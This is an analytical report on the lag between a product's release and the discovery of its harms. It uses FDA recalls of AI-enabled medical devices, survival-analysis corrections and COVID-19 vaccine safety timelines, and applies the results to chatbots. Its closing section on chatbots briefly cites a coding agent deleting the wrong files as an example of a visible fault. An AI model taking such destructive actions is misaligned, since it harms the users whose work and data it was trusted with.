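*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list, authorized up to August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorization. The middle half of these times ranged from 263 to 1,092 days, or roughly nine months to three years. The recall data came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which reported the same 43 recalled devices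 and a median of 1.2 years. Because the two papers share this data, they count as one piece of evidence.

The figures of 182 and 43 differ so much mainly because they count different things. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so a device with five recalls adds five events, and one recall that covers five listed devices also adds five. Ren and colleagues counted each device once. If one device has five recalls in its first year and another has a single recall in its third, five of the six pairings (83%) fall within 12 months, but only one of the two devices has a recall that early. Recalled devices in Lee's data had three events each on average, and the number varied widely, so a few devices with many recalls could have raised or lowered the 43.4%.

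The choice of method seems to have had little effect on the timing. In the data Ren and colleagues used, a quarter of the recalled devices were recalled within 263 days and half within 458, so between 25% and 50% were recalled within a year. Lee's figure of 43.4% is within that range.

The difference between 60 and 43 recalled devices is harder to explain, but the two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently. Lee and colleagues searched about three months later and had 47 more devices, but 17 newly recalled devices in three months would be a sudden jump after 43 in the preceding decades.

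| Study | Devices | Share with a recall | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and colleagues | 28,246 cleared, 2008–2017 | 12.6% by 9 years | No median given |
| Dubin and colleagues | 310 with premarket approval, 2008–2017 | 32.0% by 9 years | No median given |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 193 high-risk, approved 2014–2023 | 35.2% by July 2025 (serious recalls only) | Median 2.6 years |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 AI-enabled | 8.2% by 5 years | 43.4% of events within 1 year |
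| Ren and colleagues | 903 AI-enabled, authorized by August 2024 | 4.8% by August 2024 | Median 1.3 years |

### Whether AI-enabled devices fail sooner than others

Lee and colleagues say their 43.4% is about double the rate for all cleared devices, citing Dubin and colleagues. But the text of Dubin's paper doesn't state what share of recalls came in the first year, so this claim is hard to check.

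As a rough comparison, if the recalls of ordinary cleared devices were spread evenly over nine years, 12.6% would be about 1.4% of devices a year. AI-enabled devices had more than twice that rate in their first year, but by the fifth year the totals would be close, at 8.2% for AI-enabled devices and about 7% for the others. On this assumption, AI-enabled devices are recalled only slightly more often than other cleared devices, but earlier. But if ordinary devices are also recalled mostly in their early years, which seems likely for anything with a design flaw, AI-enabled devices are less unusual than this comparison suggests.

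The two medians in the table aren't a fair comparison either. High-risk devices took a median of 2.6 years to reach a recall and AI-enabled devices took 1.3, but the AI-enabled devices are newer, so there has been less time for late recalls to occur. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices grew from fewer than 700 in 2023 to 1,247 in August 2025 (Healthcare Brew, 2025), so many of them have had only a year or two in which to be recalled.

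The kind of device may matter more than the presence of AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 29 of the 239 products that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but for only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). After adjustment for other features, the combined products had about 4.5 times the hazard of recall. An AI-enabled scanner can have a bad cable or overheat like any other scanner, and recalls for such faults count in the AI total. Frontier AI products are closer to the software-only group, where the evidence on recalls is limited to 14 recalled devices.

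Testing before release seems to have reduced recalls, though the evidence is uneven. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren's data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was considerably smaller after adjustment for other features.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units and have departments that handle complaints, so faults in their devices are more likely to be discovered.

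### Faults that show at once and faults that build up

Most recalls of AI-enabled devices concern failures that happen while someone is using the product. In Lee's data, 109 of the 182 events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 involved functions that were slow or stopped working, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) examined the causes companies gave. Software design accounted for 42% of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices, compared with 7% of recalls of other cleared devices. In another 23% of the AI recalls, the company was still investigating the cause.

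Faults like these can come to light in weeks. If a program labels the left lung as the right, a radiologist may notice on the first day. But an implant that slowly wears down or injures the tissue around it can pass every test for years. Dhawan and colleagues found recalls for 14.6% of implants and fixation devices (6 of 41) and 4.1% of lasers and other energy devices. Their examples of implants include Allergan's textured tissue expander, a temporary implant that stretches the skin before breast reconstruction. Allergan applied for clearance in 2010, according to the application number, and recalled the device in 2019 because of the same lymphoma that ended sales of its BIOCELL implants.

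The short median for AI-enabled devices therefore probably reflects the kind of fault more than anyone's skill at finding faults in AI. It should not be used to estimate how long it takes to discover harms that build up slowly in users.

People notice even a measurement error immediately only if they can check the answer. If a program misses slightly more tumors than it should, each miss looks like a normal scan until the patient falls ill, and even then only a comparison across many patients can show that the program is worse than promised. Such faults are probably underrepresented among early recalls.

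Some AI faults also develop only after release. Windecker and colleagues warn that a program's accuracy can drop when a hospital's patients change or the hospital buys new scanners. In such cases, the time between clearance and recall includes a period before the fault existed.

### Why the recall date can come long after discovery

Companies identified the problem in 96% of the device recalls that GAO examined. The date of discovery is therefore usually in a company's files, and the public record starts with the recall. A company must notify the FDA within 10 working days of starting a correction or removal that reduces a health risk, but this rule doesn't limit how long the company can spend deciding whether to act.

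Public reports may not show the earlier date. Ren and colleagues searched for their 903 devices in the FDA's database of adverse event reports and among safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A search by product name will miss some records, but a forecaster who watched only those sources would have had no warning of about half of these recalls.

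A recall can be delayed even after the regulator knows about a fault. GAO describes a case in which a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia sometimes overheated and burned their skin. An FDA investigator discovered the problem during a 2023 inspection and found that the manufacturer had not reported the burns, as it was required to. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall that December, at least 11 months after the discovery.

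A recall can also become stricter over time. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about a silicone breathing tube that could block patients' airways, and two days later the manufacturer issued a safety notice with advice on what to do. The company did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints dating back to March 2020.

The FDA assigns a recall's class after the recall has begun. Classifying a Class I recall took an average of 45 business days in 2020 and 32 in 2024. Since November 2024 the agency has been sending early alerts about some potentially high-risk devices before it classifies the recall, so dates since then may be a few weeks earlier even if the faults were not found any faster.

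### Software fixes that never become recalls

Under the FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), a change to a device in use is a recall only if it corrects a violation of the law, such as the device not performing as the company said it would. Any other improvement is an "enhancement", even if it makes the device safer.

In the guidance's examples, whether a change counts as a recall or an enhancement depends largely on what the company originally promised. A company sells a blood test with a stated sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it detects 95% of true cases. Restoring the sensitivity to 95% after it has slipped to 90% is a recall, while raising it from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. Similarly, a software update that gives an infusion pump a larger display because users asked for one is an enhancement, but an update that fixes a display that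 fails to show the right settings is a recall.

The company first judges which kind of change it is making. The FDA can disagree once it receives a report, but the guidance acknowledges that companies have trouble telling the two apart and that the public may hear of defects late as a result. Lee and colleagues note that their study leaves out software updates not labeled as recalls. Nobody knows how many of those updates fixed real faults. The recall data therefore can't show whether software-only devices have a very low recall rate because they are safer or because their makers fix them quietly.

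The true median time to a fix is shorter than 458 days if companies quietly fix the easy faults within weeks, leaving the slow cases to become recalls. It is longer if the quiet fixes tend to come late in a product's life. A shorter median seems more likely, because developers usually update new software most often, but there are no data to settle it.

Dubin and colleagues point out that Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, without a formal recall, although the FDA had published several updates about its safety. They also note that a recall's class is a poor guide to the total harm. The recall of DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant was only Class II, yet in their view it affected public health far more than the Class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year.

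### How far the figures apply to chatbots

The AI-enabled devices in these studies are mostly narrow tools. Windecker and colleagues found that 76.6% were for radiology and 73.5% consisted only of software. A typical device performs a defined task, such as marking suspected bleeding on a brain scan, for a trained user who can look at the same scan. Its maker has told the FDA what it is for, which provides a standard for judging whether it has failed.

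A general chatbot has no such standard for most of its uses. Users ask it about almost anything, often with no way to check the answer, and its maker rarely promises a particular level of accuracy. Under the FDA's definition, a product has few standards to violate if its maker promises little, so even a seriously harmful chatbot might rarely be recalled if the same rules applied to it.

The device figures are therefore most useful for faults that a user can see and complain about, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files. For those faults, a little over a year is a reasonable first estimate of the median time to official action, and the first public complaint would probably come much sooner. The figures are a poor guide to harms that develop over months of conversation, because almost none of the recalled AI-enabled devices could have caused harm that way.

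## Correcting the figures for harms not yet found

The median lag among discovered harms leaves out harms not yet found, which tend to be the slow ones. Suppose ten drugs go on sale together, each with a hidden danger, and regulators have warned about five of them. The lags for the other five must all be longer than those for the first five, so the true median for the ten is at least as long as the slowest case found so far.

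The right correction depends on whether the data include the products that have had no event.

### When the data include products with no event yet

A study that follows drugs from approval includes all of them, even those that have not yet received a warning. Some have gone five years without one, and nobody yet knows whether they will get one later. Statisticians call this right censoring. Dropping these drugs discards the evidence that they went five years without a warning, but counting them as safe assumes that they will never get one.

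The Kaplan–Meier method uses the five years and assumes nothing about the sixth. Here are eight invented products:

| Product | Years on the market when the data end | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Year 2 |
| B | 3 | None yet |
| C | 11 | Year 4 |
| D | 5 | None yet |
| E | 6 | None yet |
| F | 14 | Year 9 |
| G | 12 | None yet |
| H | 15 | None yet |

For each age at which a product got a warning, the researcher calculates the share of products still under observation that did not get one, then multiplies these shares together. In year 2, all eight products were under observation and one got a warning, leaving 7/8 (87.5%) without one. By year 4, A had already had its warning and B's data had run out. Five of the remaining six got no warning that year, so the estimated share without a warning fell to 87.5% × 5/6 = 72.9%. By year 9, only F, G and H were still under observation and one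 of them got a warning, so the estimate fell to 72.9% × 2/3 = 48.6%.

The estimated chance of a warning within 15 years is therefore 51%, compared with 37.5% by simple count (three of eight). The median time to a warning changes even more, from 4 years for the three warnings alone (in years 2, 4 and 9) to 9 years, when the estimated share of products without a warning first falls below half.

That second median can be calculated only because more than half of the products eventually get a warning. Most drugs never get one, so studies of drugs usually report either the share that have a warning by a certain age or the median among only the drugs that got one.

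In the 548 drugs that Lasser and colleagues followed, the correction raised the share with a new boxed warning or withdrawal from 10.2% by simple count to 20% over 25 years. It made less difference for withdrawals alone, raising the share from 2.9% to 4%. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, so even fairly new drugs had already passed the period when withdrawal was most likely.

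The method assumes that new products face the same risk at each age as older ones did, and that products don't drop out of observation for reasons connected with their harms. The first assumption may have failed for drugs, because those approved later seem to have had more warnings. Going by the counts in The Hospitalist, at most 19.5% of the drugs in Frank's later study had gained a boxed warning or left the market. Public Citizen gave the corrected chance of either happening within 25 years as one in three, well above the 20% in the first study. The late part of the first estimate rested on very few drugs, since only those approved around 1975 could have had 25 years of follow-up by 2000.

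### When the data include only products with a known harm

A Kaplan–Meier estimate requires the number of products at risk, which a list of withdrawn drugs doesn't include. Databases of side-effect reports similarly lack the number of patients at risk. *A multi-database pharmacovigilance study*, which examined reports on two brain-tumor drugs, did not use Kaplan–Meier because such databases don't follow patients who took a drug and were not harmed.

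This kind of selection is called right truncation, and it makes delays look shorter in recent cases. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 31 March could be in that group only by dying within 5 days, while someone who fell ill on 20 March could have survived for 16. The average time to death would look shorter for the later patients even if the disease had not changed.

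The size of the effect is easy to calculate if undiscovered harms have the same chance of discovery every year, because lags then follow an exponential distribution. With a mean lag of 10 years, the share of harms found within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), and half are found within 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 years.

Now take only the products launched 8 years before the data end. By then people have found 1 − e^(−0.8) = 55% of their harms. The median among those is the time by which half of the 55%, or 27.5%, had come to light, which is −10 × ln(1 − 0.275) = 3.2 years. The same calculation for other launch dates gives:

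| Years from launch to the end of the data | Share of harms found | Median lag among those found (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 55% | 3.2 |
| 15 | 78% | 4.9 |
| 30 | 95% | 6.4 |
| 50 | 99% | 6.9 |

Someone comparing the 30-year-old products with the 3-year-old ones would think that harms were being discovered more than four times as fast, even though the speed of discovery had not changed.

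One correction applies the Kaplan–Meier method in reverse, starting from the longest lags. Suppose researchers collect 20 withdrawn drugs. Twelve went on sale ten years before the data end, and six of those left the market within five years. The other eight went on sale five years before the data end, so all eight necessarily left within five years. In total, 14 of the 20 (70%) left within five years. But only the twelve older drugs could show a longer lag, and among them the share was 50%. Seaman and colleagues describe the full method, which repeats this comparison for every length of lag.

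Even the corrected 50% applies only to drugs withdrawn within ten years. The data don't show how many drugs will take longer to be withdrawn. A researcher can fit a curve to the observed lags and extend it past the last observation, but a good fit to those lags isn't evidence that the curve is right about longer ones.

*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the corrected figure depends on the choice of curve. It covers 64 French patients who developed lymphoma after taking anti-TNF drugs, which treat arthritis and Crohn's disease. The lags are times from treatment to illness in individual patients, not times to the discovery of a harm, but the mathematics is the same. An exponential curve gave an average of 135 weeks from first treatment to lymphoma without a correction for truncation,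 and 581 weeks with it. A Weibull curve, which lets the risk rise or fall over time, also gave 135 weeks without the correction but only 193 with it. The Weibull curve seemed to fit best, though the 95% interval for its corrected average ran from 150 to 432 weeks.

Collecting more cases doesn't remove the bias from ignoring truncation. Leroy and colleagues simulated cases whose lags followed an exponential curve, with an observation period long enough to include 80% of the lags. When they ignored truncation, the estimated rate was about two and a half times too high with either 100 or 500 cases.

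### Whether harms are really found sooner now

Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, regrouped the 462 withdrawn products that Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) had collected. The median time from launch to first withdrawal was 37 years for products launched before 1961, 17 years for 1961–1975, 6 years for 1976–1990 and 3 years for 1991–2013. Rawson took this as a sign of much better safety monitoring and did not discuss truncation.

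A selection effect in the opposite direction makes the 37-year figure too long. The researchers searched for withdrawals from 1950 onward, so a drug launched in 1900 could enter the data only if it had stayed on the market for at least 50 years. Any Victorian remedy that doctors abandoned after five years is missing. Twenty-three of the products date from before 1900. In the earlier study of drugs withdrawn over deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues (2015) found a gap of 127 years between the first recorded use of ethyl nitrite in 1850 and the first reported death.

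Right truncation can explain about a third of the later fall, from 17 years to 6. Every drug launched by 1990 had at least 23 years to be withdrawn before the data ended in 2013. About a quarter of the 1961–1975 group took longer than 22 years. Without those drugs, the older group's median would be about 13 or 14 years, judging from the published quartiles.

Truncation matters more for the newest group, some of which had been on sale for only a year or two. If launches were spread evenly from 1991 to 2013 and lags were the same as for the 1961–1975 group, the observed median would be about 8 years. Truncation alone could therefore account for 9 of the 14 years by which the median fell, from 17 to 3. The rest of the fall looks real, but this is a rough calculation from quartiles.

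Rawson also found that the median time from first report to withdrawal fell from 5 years for 1961–1975 launches to 2 years and then 1 year for later launches. That weakens Onakpoya's finding of no consistent trend, although truncation also shortens this interval.

Canadian data allow a fairer comparison, because *How safe are new drugs?* gives the total number of approvals and exact dates for all 22 withdrawals. The last drugs in the study were approved at the end of 2009, and follow-up ended on 1 October 2013, so every drug had at least 1,370 days of follow-up. The last column of the table includes only withdrawals within 1,370 days of approval.

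| Approved | New drugs | Withdrawn by October 2013 | Median years to withdrawal | Withdrawn within 1,370 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 129 | 5 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 1995–1999 | 166 | 7 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 2000–2004 | 119 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2005–2009 | 114 | 5 | 3.3 | 4 |

The median lag was about three times as long in the first group as in the last, but the last group was followed for less time, so no drug in it could have had a lag longer than 8.8 years. Four of the five withdrawals in the first group took longer than that, including synthetic salmon calcitonin, which Canada withdrew over a cancer risk after 21 years on the market. At equal follow-up, 7 of 295 drugs from the 1990s (2.4%) and 5 of 233 from the 2000s (2.1%) were withdrawn within 1,370 days. These numbers are very small, but they show no sign of faster withdrawal.

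### Harms that nobody ever finds

Both corrections deal with harms that will be found later. Many products will never have a safety event at all, and medical statisticians have a model for this, which they developed for patients who are cured and never relapse. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), the standard version goes back to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. It treats the population as a mixture:

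S(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × S₀(*t*)

Here S(*t*) is the share of all products with no event by time *t*, *p* is the share that will never have one, and S₀(*t*) is the share still without an event among products that will eventually have one. As time passes, S₀(*t*) falls toward zero and S(*t*) levels off at *p*.

It is hard to know whether the number of harms found has really leveled off. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) points out that when follow-up is too short, a case with no event so far could be one that will never have an event or one that will have it later. If 30% of 200 products have a harm that will eventually be found, with an average lag of 5 years, then on average about 20 of the harms will be found by year 2 and 38 by year 5. If 60% of the products have such a harm and the average lag is 13.1 years, the expected numbers are 17 and 38. No study of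 this size could reliably tell these two cases apart after five years, but by year 20 the expected totals would be about 59 and 94.

Researchers can test whether follow-up is long enough, but those tests depend on the far end of the curve, where few products are left. *No cure for cure models* calls it "wishful thinking" to draw conclusions about the distant future from that part of the curve.

The model also can't distinguish a safe product from a harmful one whose harm nobody will ever recognize. People may never suspect a drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness, and another drug may leave the market for commercial reasons before anyone notices its dangers. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 products because companies had dropped them for purely commercial reasons. If any of those had a serious hidden harm, it may never be found. Event data therefore can't be used to estimate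 how many harms stay undiscovered. That would take a separate search, such as a large study of old drugs that nobody suspects.

### What a clean record is worth

Some years without a warning are only fairly weak evidence that a product is safe. In the study by Downing and colleagues, 32% of products had a safety event, half of them within 4.2 years. Of 100 such products, 16 would have an event by then, and 16 of the remaining 84 would have one later. A product with no event in its first 4.2 years would therefore still have a 16/84, or about 19%, chance of a later one, compared with 32% at the start.

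If a share *q* of products eventually have an event, and a fraction *F* of those events have happened by a given age, then a product with no event by that age has a *q*(1 − *F*)/(1 − *qF*) chance of having one later. With Downing's quartiles, this chance is 26% after 2.5 years without an event and 11% after 6.

These figures assume, among other things, that 32% is the final share of products with an event, although the median follow-up was only 11.7 years. If half of all products eventually had an event, with exponentially distributed lags and a median lag of 8 years, 15% of products would have had one by 4.2 years, 29% by 10 years and 32% by 11.7 years. Downing's corresponding figures are 16%, 31% and 32%, so the data can hardly rule this out. But the chance of a later event after 4.2 years without one would then be 41% instead of 19%.

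The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the ones in the study, and that people use it and look for harms about as much. If people discover harms at half the usual speed, five years without an official safety event count as only two and a half, and the chance of one is still 26%. The chance that the product has an undiscovered harm is higher than the calculated chance of a safety event, because some harms never lead to one.

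### Checks on a published estimate

A reader can often spot these errors from a paper's methods and main table.

- If every product in the sample has had the event, the sample is right-truncated. Its median applies only to harms found by the end of the data.
- If the slower lags are nearly as long as the newest products' follow-up, some late events are probably missing. In the study of accelerated-approval cancer drugs by Mooghali and colleagues, a quarter of the lags were longer than 3.8 years, but the newest drugs had little more than four years of follow-up.
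- If a paper says that recent products were caught sooner, it should compare old and new ones at the same age. Frank and colleagues did this when they compared the share of drugs affected before and after the user-fee law.
- If the Kaplan–Meier share is far above the simple count, as in Lasser's study, many products were still too new to judge. Downing's 32.0% by simple count and 30.8% by Kaplan–Meier at ten years are close, so unfinished follow-up probably had little effect on the first decade.
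- If the curve is flat at the end, the number of products still under observation there shows how much that means. A flat stretch based on six old drugs is almost no evidence that the remaining products are safe.
- If the sample includes products launched long before the records begin, their quick failures are missing and the past will look slower than it was.

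## Adjusting for how fast people are exposed

Even a corrected median depends on how quickly the products in the sample gained users. Some new cancer drugs reach only a few thousand patients in their first year, while a popular chatbot can reach millions of people within weeks. More users produce more cases, so some of the chatbot's harms should be discovered sooner. The size of this effect depends on the kind of harm, and for some harms the number of users makes almost no difference.

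### A simple model

The number of extra cases on record is roughly:

exposure × excess rate × share of cases reported

The excess rate is the number of cases that the product causes per person-year. The harm is recognized once the number of recorded cases passes some threshold. Suppose a product causes 2 extra cases of an illness per 100,000 person-years, and doctors report a tenth of them. That adds one recorded case for every 500,000 person-years. If ten cases are enough to convince a regulator, recognition takes 5 million person-years, which is five years with a million users but 18 days with 100 million.

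The number of cases needed to detect a harm depends mostly on how common the illness is without the product. A handful can be enough for an illness as rare as the lymphoma that develops around breast implants, but detecting a small rise in a common illness takes hundreds, because chance alone can change the count by as much as the product does.

### A small rise in a common harm

Let *b* be the background rate and *d* the excess rate, both per person-year. The exposure needed to detect the excess is approximately:

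*T* ≈ 6.18 × *b* ÷ *d*²

If the product has no effect, researchers expect *b* × *T* cases in *T* person-years, with a standard deviation of √(*b* × *T*). A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the expected number. For an 80% chance of an alarm when the harm is real (80% power), the true excess, *d* × *T*, must be another 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold. So *d* × *T* must equal 2.487 × √(*b* × *T*), which gives *T* ≈ 6.18 × *b* / *d*².

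Suicide has a background rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year. If a product raises that rate by 10%, then *b* is 0.00014, *d* is 0.000014, and *T* is about 4.4 million person-years. In that time researchers would expect 618 suicides without the product's effect and 680 with it. The alarm goes off at about 659 suicides.

| Rise in the suicide rate | Person-years needed | With a million users | With a billion users |
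|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180,000 | 2 months | 1.5 hours |
| 10% | 4.4 million | 4.4 years | 1.6 days |
| 5% | 18 million | 18 years | 6 days |
| 1% | 440 million | 440 years | 5 months |

Halving the size of the effect quadruples the exposure needed. The formula assumes that researchers know the background rate exactly, count every case and test for only one harm. If they have to estimate the background rate from an equally large group of non-users, they need twice as many person-years in each group. If they test 100 outcomes at the 5% level, they should expect about five false alarms from a harmless product.

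### Why a billion users don't mean detection in two days

The 1.6 days in the table is the time it takes for random error to become small enough to detect the harm. Somebody still has to find out which of the people who died had used the product. A chatbot company knows who its users are but usually not which of them have died, and death certificates don't record chatbot use.

Without that link, researchers can look only at the national total. If a tenth of the population uses the product, a 10% rise among users is a 1% rise nationally. Detecting a rise that small takes about 440 million person-years of data, which is more than a year of death records for the whole United States. By then, the economy or a change in how coroners classify deaths could easily have moved the national rate by more than 1%.

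Linked records would solve that problem but would not remove bias, because users may differ from non-users in age, sex, loneliness or mental health. If users' suicide rate would have been 10% below average without the product, a 10% rise caused by the product would bring it almost back to the average, and a simple comparison would miss the increase.

Having more users doesn't correct an error in the estimated background rate. In a billion person-years, researchers would expect 140,000 suicides, with a standard deviation of 374. If their estimate of the background rate were 1% too low, they would see 1,400 unexplained deaths, which is nearly four standard deviations, and would be very confident that a harmless product was killing people.

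Incomplete reporting also makes harms harder to detect. If half of all cases are consistently recorded, researchers need twice the exposure to collect the same number of cases. But if news coverage raises the share from 50% to 55%, the count rises by 10% with no change in the harm. Lawsuits over individual suicides can draw attention to a possible harm much earlier, but they don't show whether the rate has risen.

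### Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccines are a good test of the model because tens of millions of people received them within months and health authorities counted the doses. Two kinds of vaccine turned out to have a rare, serious side effect.

The vaccines from AstraZeneca and Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) could cause clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, in patients who also had too few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination is so rare that even a few cases stand out. According to *Overview of approved COVID-19 vaccines in the EU* (Zethelius, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), on 12 March 2021, about six weeks after the EU approved the AstraZeneca vaccine, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reviewing clots in people who had received it.

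The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reported 25 cases of unusual types of clot among about 20 million people vaccinated by 16 March. The agency also had 469 reports of clots of all kinds, fewer than it would expect in the general population, so a regulator who watched only the total would have been reassured about the vaccine.

Regulators disagreed about what the cases meant. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) called a causal link possible but not proven, while the UK regulator said the evidence did not suggest one, according to the review *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events*. Zethelius and colleagues say the EMA concluded that same day that the clots were a side effect, but the EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* still described the link as unproven on 31 March.

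The United States never authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine, but it authorized Janssen's on 27 February. On 13 April, 45 days later, US health agencies recommended pausing its use. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, attributed the pause to six cases in 6.8 million doses, all in women aged 18 to 48. They wanted doctors to know about the condition quickly, partly because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

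MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) reported 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses by 21 April, in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. Twelve involved clots in the brain's veins, the type that had prompted the pause. The number of cases of that type had doubled in nine days, while doses rose by only 17%. Some of the new patients had probably fallen ill before the pause but were reported later. Doctors may have recognized others because they now knew what to look for. The share of cases that get reported can therefore jump as soon as a regulator announces a suspicion.

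An ordinary trial would have been too small to establish this risk. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine in a trial and none develops the clots, the true rate could still be as high as 150 per million, by the rule of three. The recorded rate was about 2 per million doses overall and 7 per million among women aged 18 to 49. One man in Janssen's main trial did develop the condition, but one case could not show that the vaccine had caused it.

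### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

The FDA authorized the messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna on 11 and 18 December 2020. A rare side effect was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Young men sometimes get myocarditis without any vaccine, so a single case after vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it.

*Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) lists 1,226 US reports of myocarditis after about 296 million mRNA doses by 11 June 2021. The count includes pericarditis, an inflammation of the tissue around the heart. The rate, about 4 reports per million doses, was roughly twice the recorded rate of clots after the Janssen vaccine, and 37 times as many mRNA doses had been given. Yet US authorities took almost four times as long to issue their first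 national advice to doctors about myocarditis as they did about the clots.

| Harm | Event | Date in 2021 | Days since first US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clots (Janssen) | US agencies recommend a pause | 13 April | 45 |
| Clots (Janssen) | Vaccination resumes with a warning | 23 April | 55 |
| Myocarditis (mRNA) | Israel alerts US officials | 28 February | 79 |
| Myocarditis (mRNA) | CDC posts advice for doctors | 28 May | 168 |
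| Myocarditis (mRNA) | FDA adds the risk to vaccine fact sheets | 25 June | 196 |

Part of the explanation is that total doses are the wrong measure of exposure. Gargano and colleagues found 40.6 reports per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with 2.4 among older men and 1.0 among older women, but most early US doses went to older people. Israel had far fewer people to vaccinate, but it had offered the vaccine to teenagers aged 16 and over since late January, according to a 2025 report from Senator Ron Johnson's office.

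The early American data looked different. On 1 March a CDC official wrote "we aren't seeing an increase in myocarditis", in an email released by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025). The US government's *Summary of VAERS Reports of myocarditis, pericarditis and myopericarditis*, a reply to Israel's questions, compared 27 American cases with about 40 in Israel and gave a US rate of 0.7 per million doses. Of the 19 American cases with a known dose number, 12 followed the first dose, whereas by June about three-quarters of cases followed the second.

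The pace of vaccination probably did not delay recognition of the myocarditis risk. *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination* (Buoninfante, Andeweg and colleagues, 2024) cites an Israeli study in which vaccinated people had 3.24 times the risk of unvaccinated people. A direct calculation shows that about eight cases would be enough to detect an effect that large where researchers expected two or three. Israel already had about 40 cases in February, but nobody could interpret them without knowing how many to expect.

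Underreporting seems to have been a bigger obstacle in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *GOP Senate report finds Biden health officials misled public* quoted a 17 May email in which John Su, a CDC official, wrote that his team was not finding cases in VAERS, the national reporting system: "Seemingly, providers aren't reporting these cases to VAERS." Israel's health ministry had an active surveillance program for myocarditis. By June it had counted 148 cases among more than 5 million vaccinated people, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative. Even if everyone in that group had received two doses, that is about 15 cases per million doses, well over three times the American figure. Some of the gap may reflect the ages of the people vaccinated.

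In *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Post-mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023), Alami, Villeneuve and colleagues checked when the American reports became statistically convincing. They compared how often myocarditis appeared in reports about mRNA vaccines with how often it appeared in reports about other vaccines. This measure began to climb in early March and became clearly positive around May.

The remaining delay was in telling the public. On 21 May, the Louisiana Department of Health sent doctors its own alert, *Reports of Myocarditis/Pericarditis Occurring After COVID-19 Vaccination* (2021). The CDC drafted a national alert that month, but the FDA objected to the wording, and on 28 May the CDC posted advice on its website instead. In another message released by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the CDC told vaccination program staff that its two main monitoring systems had found no signal.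 The message has no visible date, but it recommends vaccination from age 12, so it dates from May or later. According to Johnson's report, draft notes from late May recorded a signal in one of those systems for people aged 16 to 24.

Johnson, a Republican critic of the vaccination campaign, concludes that officials knew of the risk and played it down. Ophir and Shir-Raz (2026), in *Real-time pharmacovigilance and cardiac risk communication during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign*, count three to four months between Israel's warning and clear information for doctors and the public. They are also critics of the vaccines, and they can't fully establish where their leaked Israeli data came from, but the dates of the public announcements are not in dispute. Officials' caution in March seems defensible, given how little the American reports showed. Their caution in the weeks after mid-April is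 harder to defend, because CDC officials were already discussing a signal in Israeli and US military data.

A warning might not have stopped vaccination. In June the CDC's advisers concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risk. They estimated that a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospitalizations over four months and cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. Still, Americans received most of those 296 million doses after Israel's warning. When a product spreads this fast, a three-month delay affects far more people than it would for an ordinary new drug.

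### How fast AI products gain users

AI products have spread faster than nearly any drug. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 800 million weekly users. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. For comparison, the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that more than 80 million patients had taken the painkiller rofecoxib, which was on sale for about five years.

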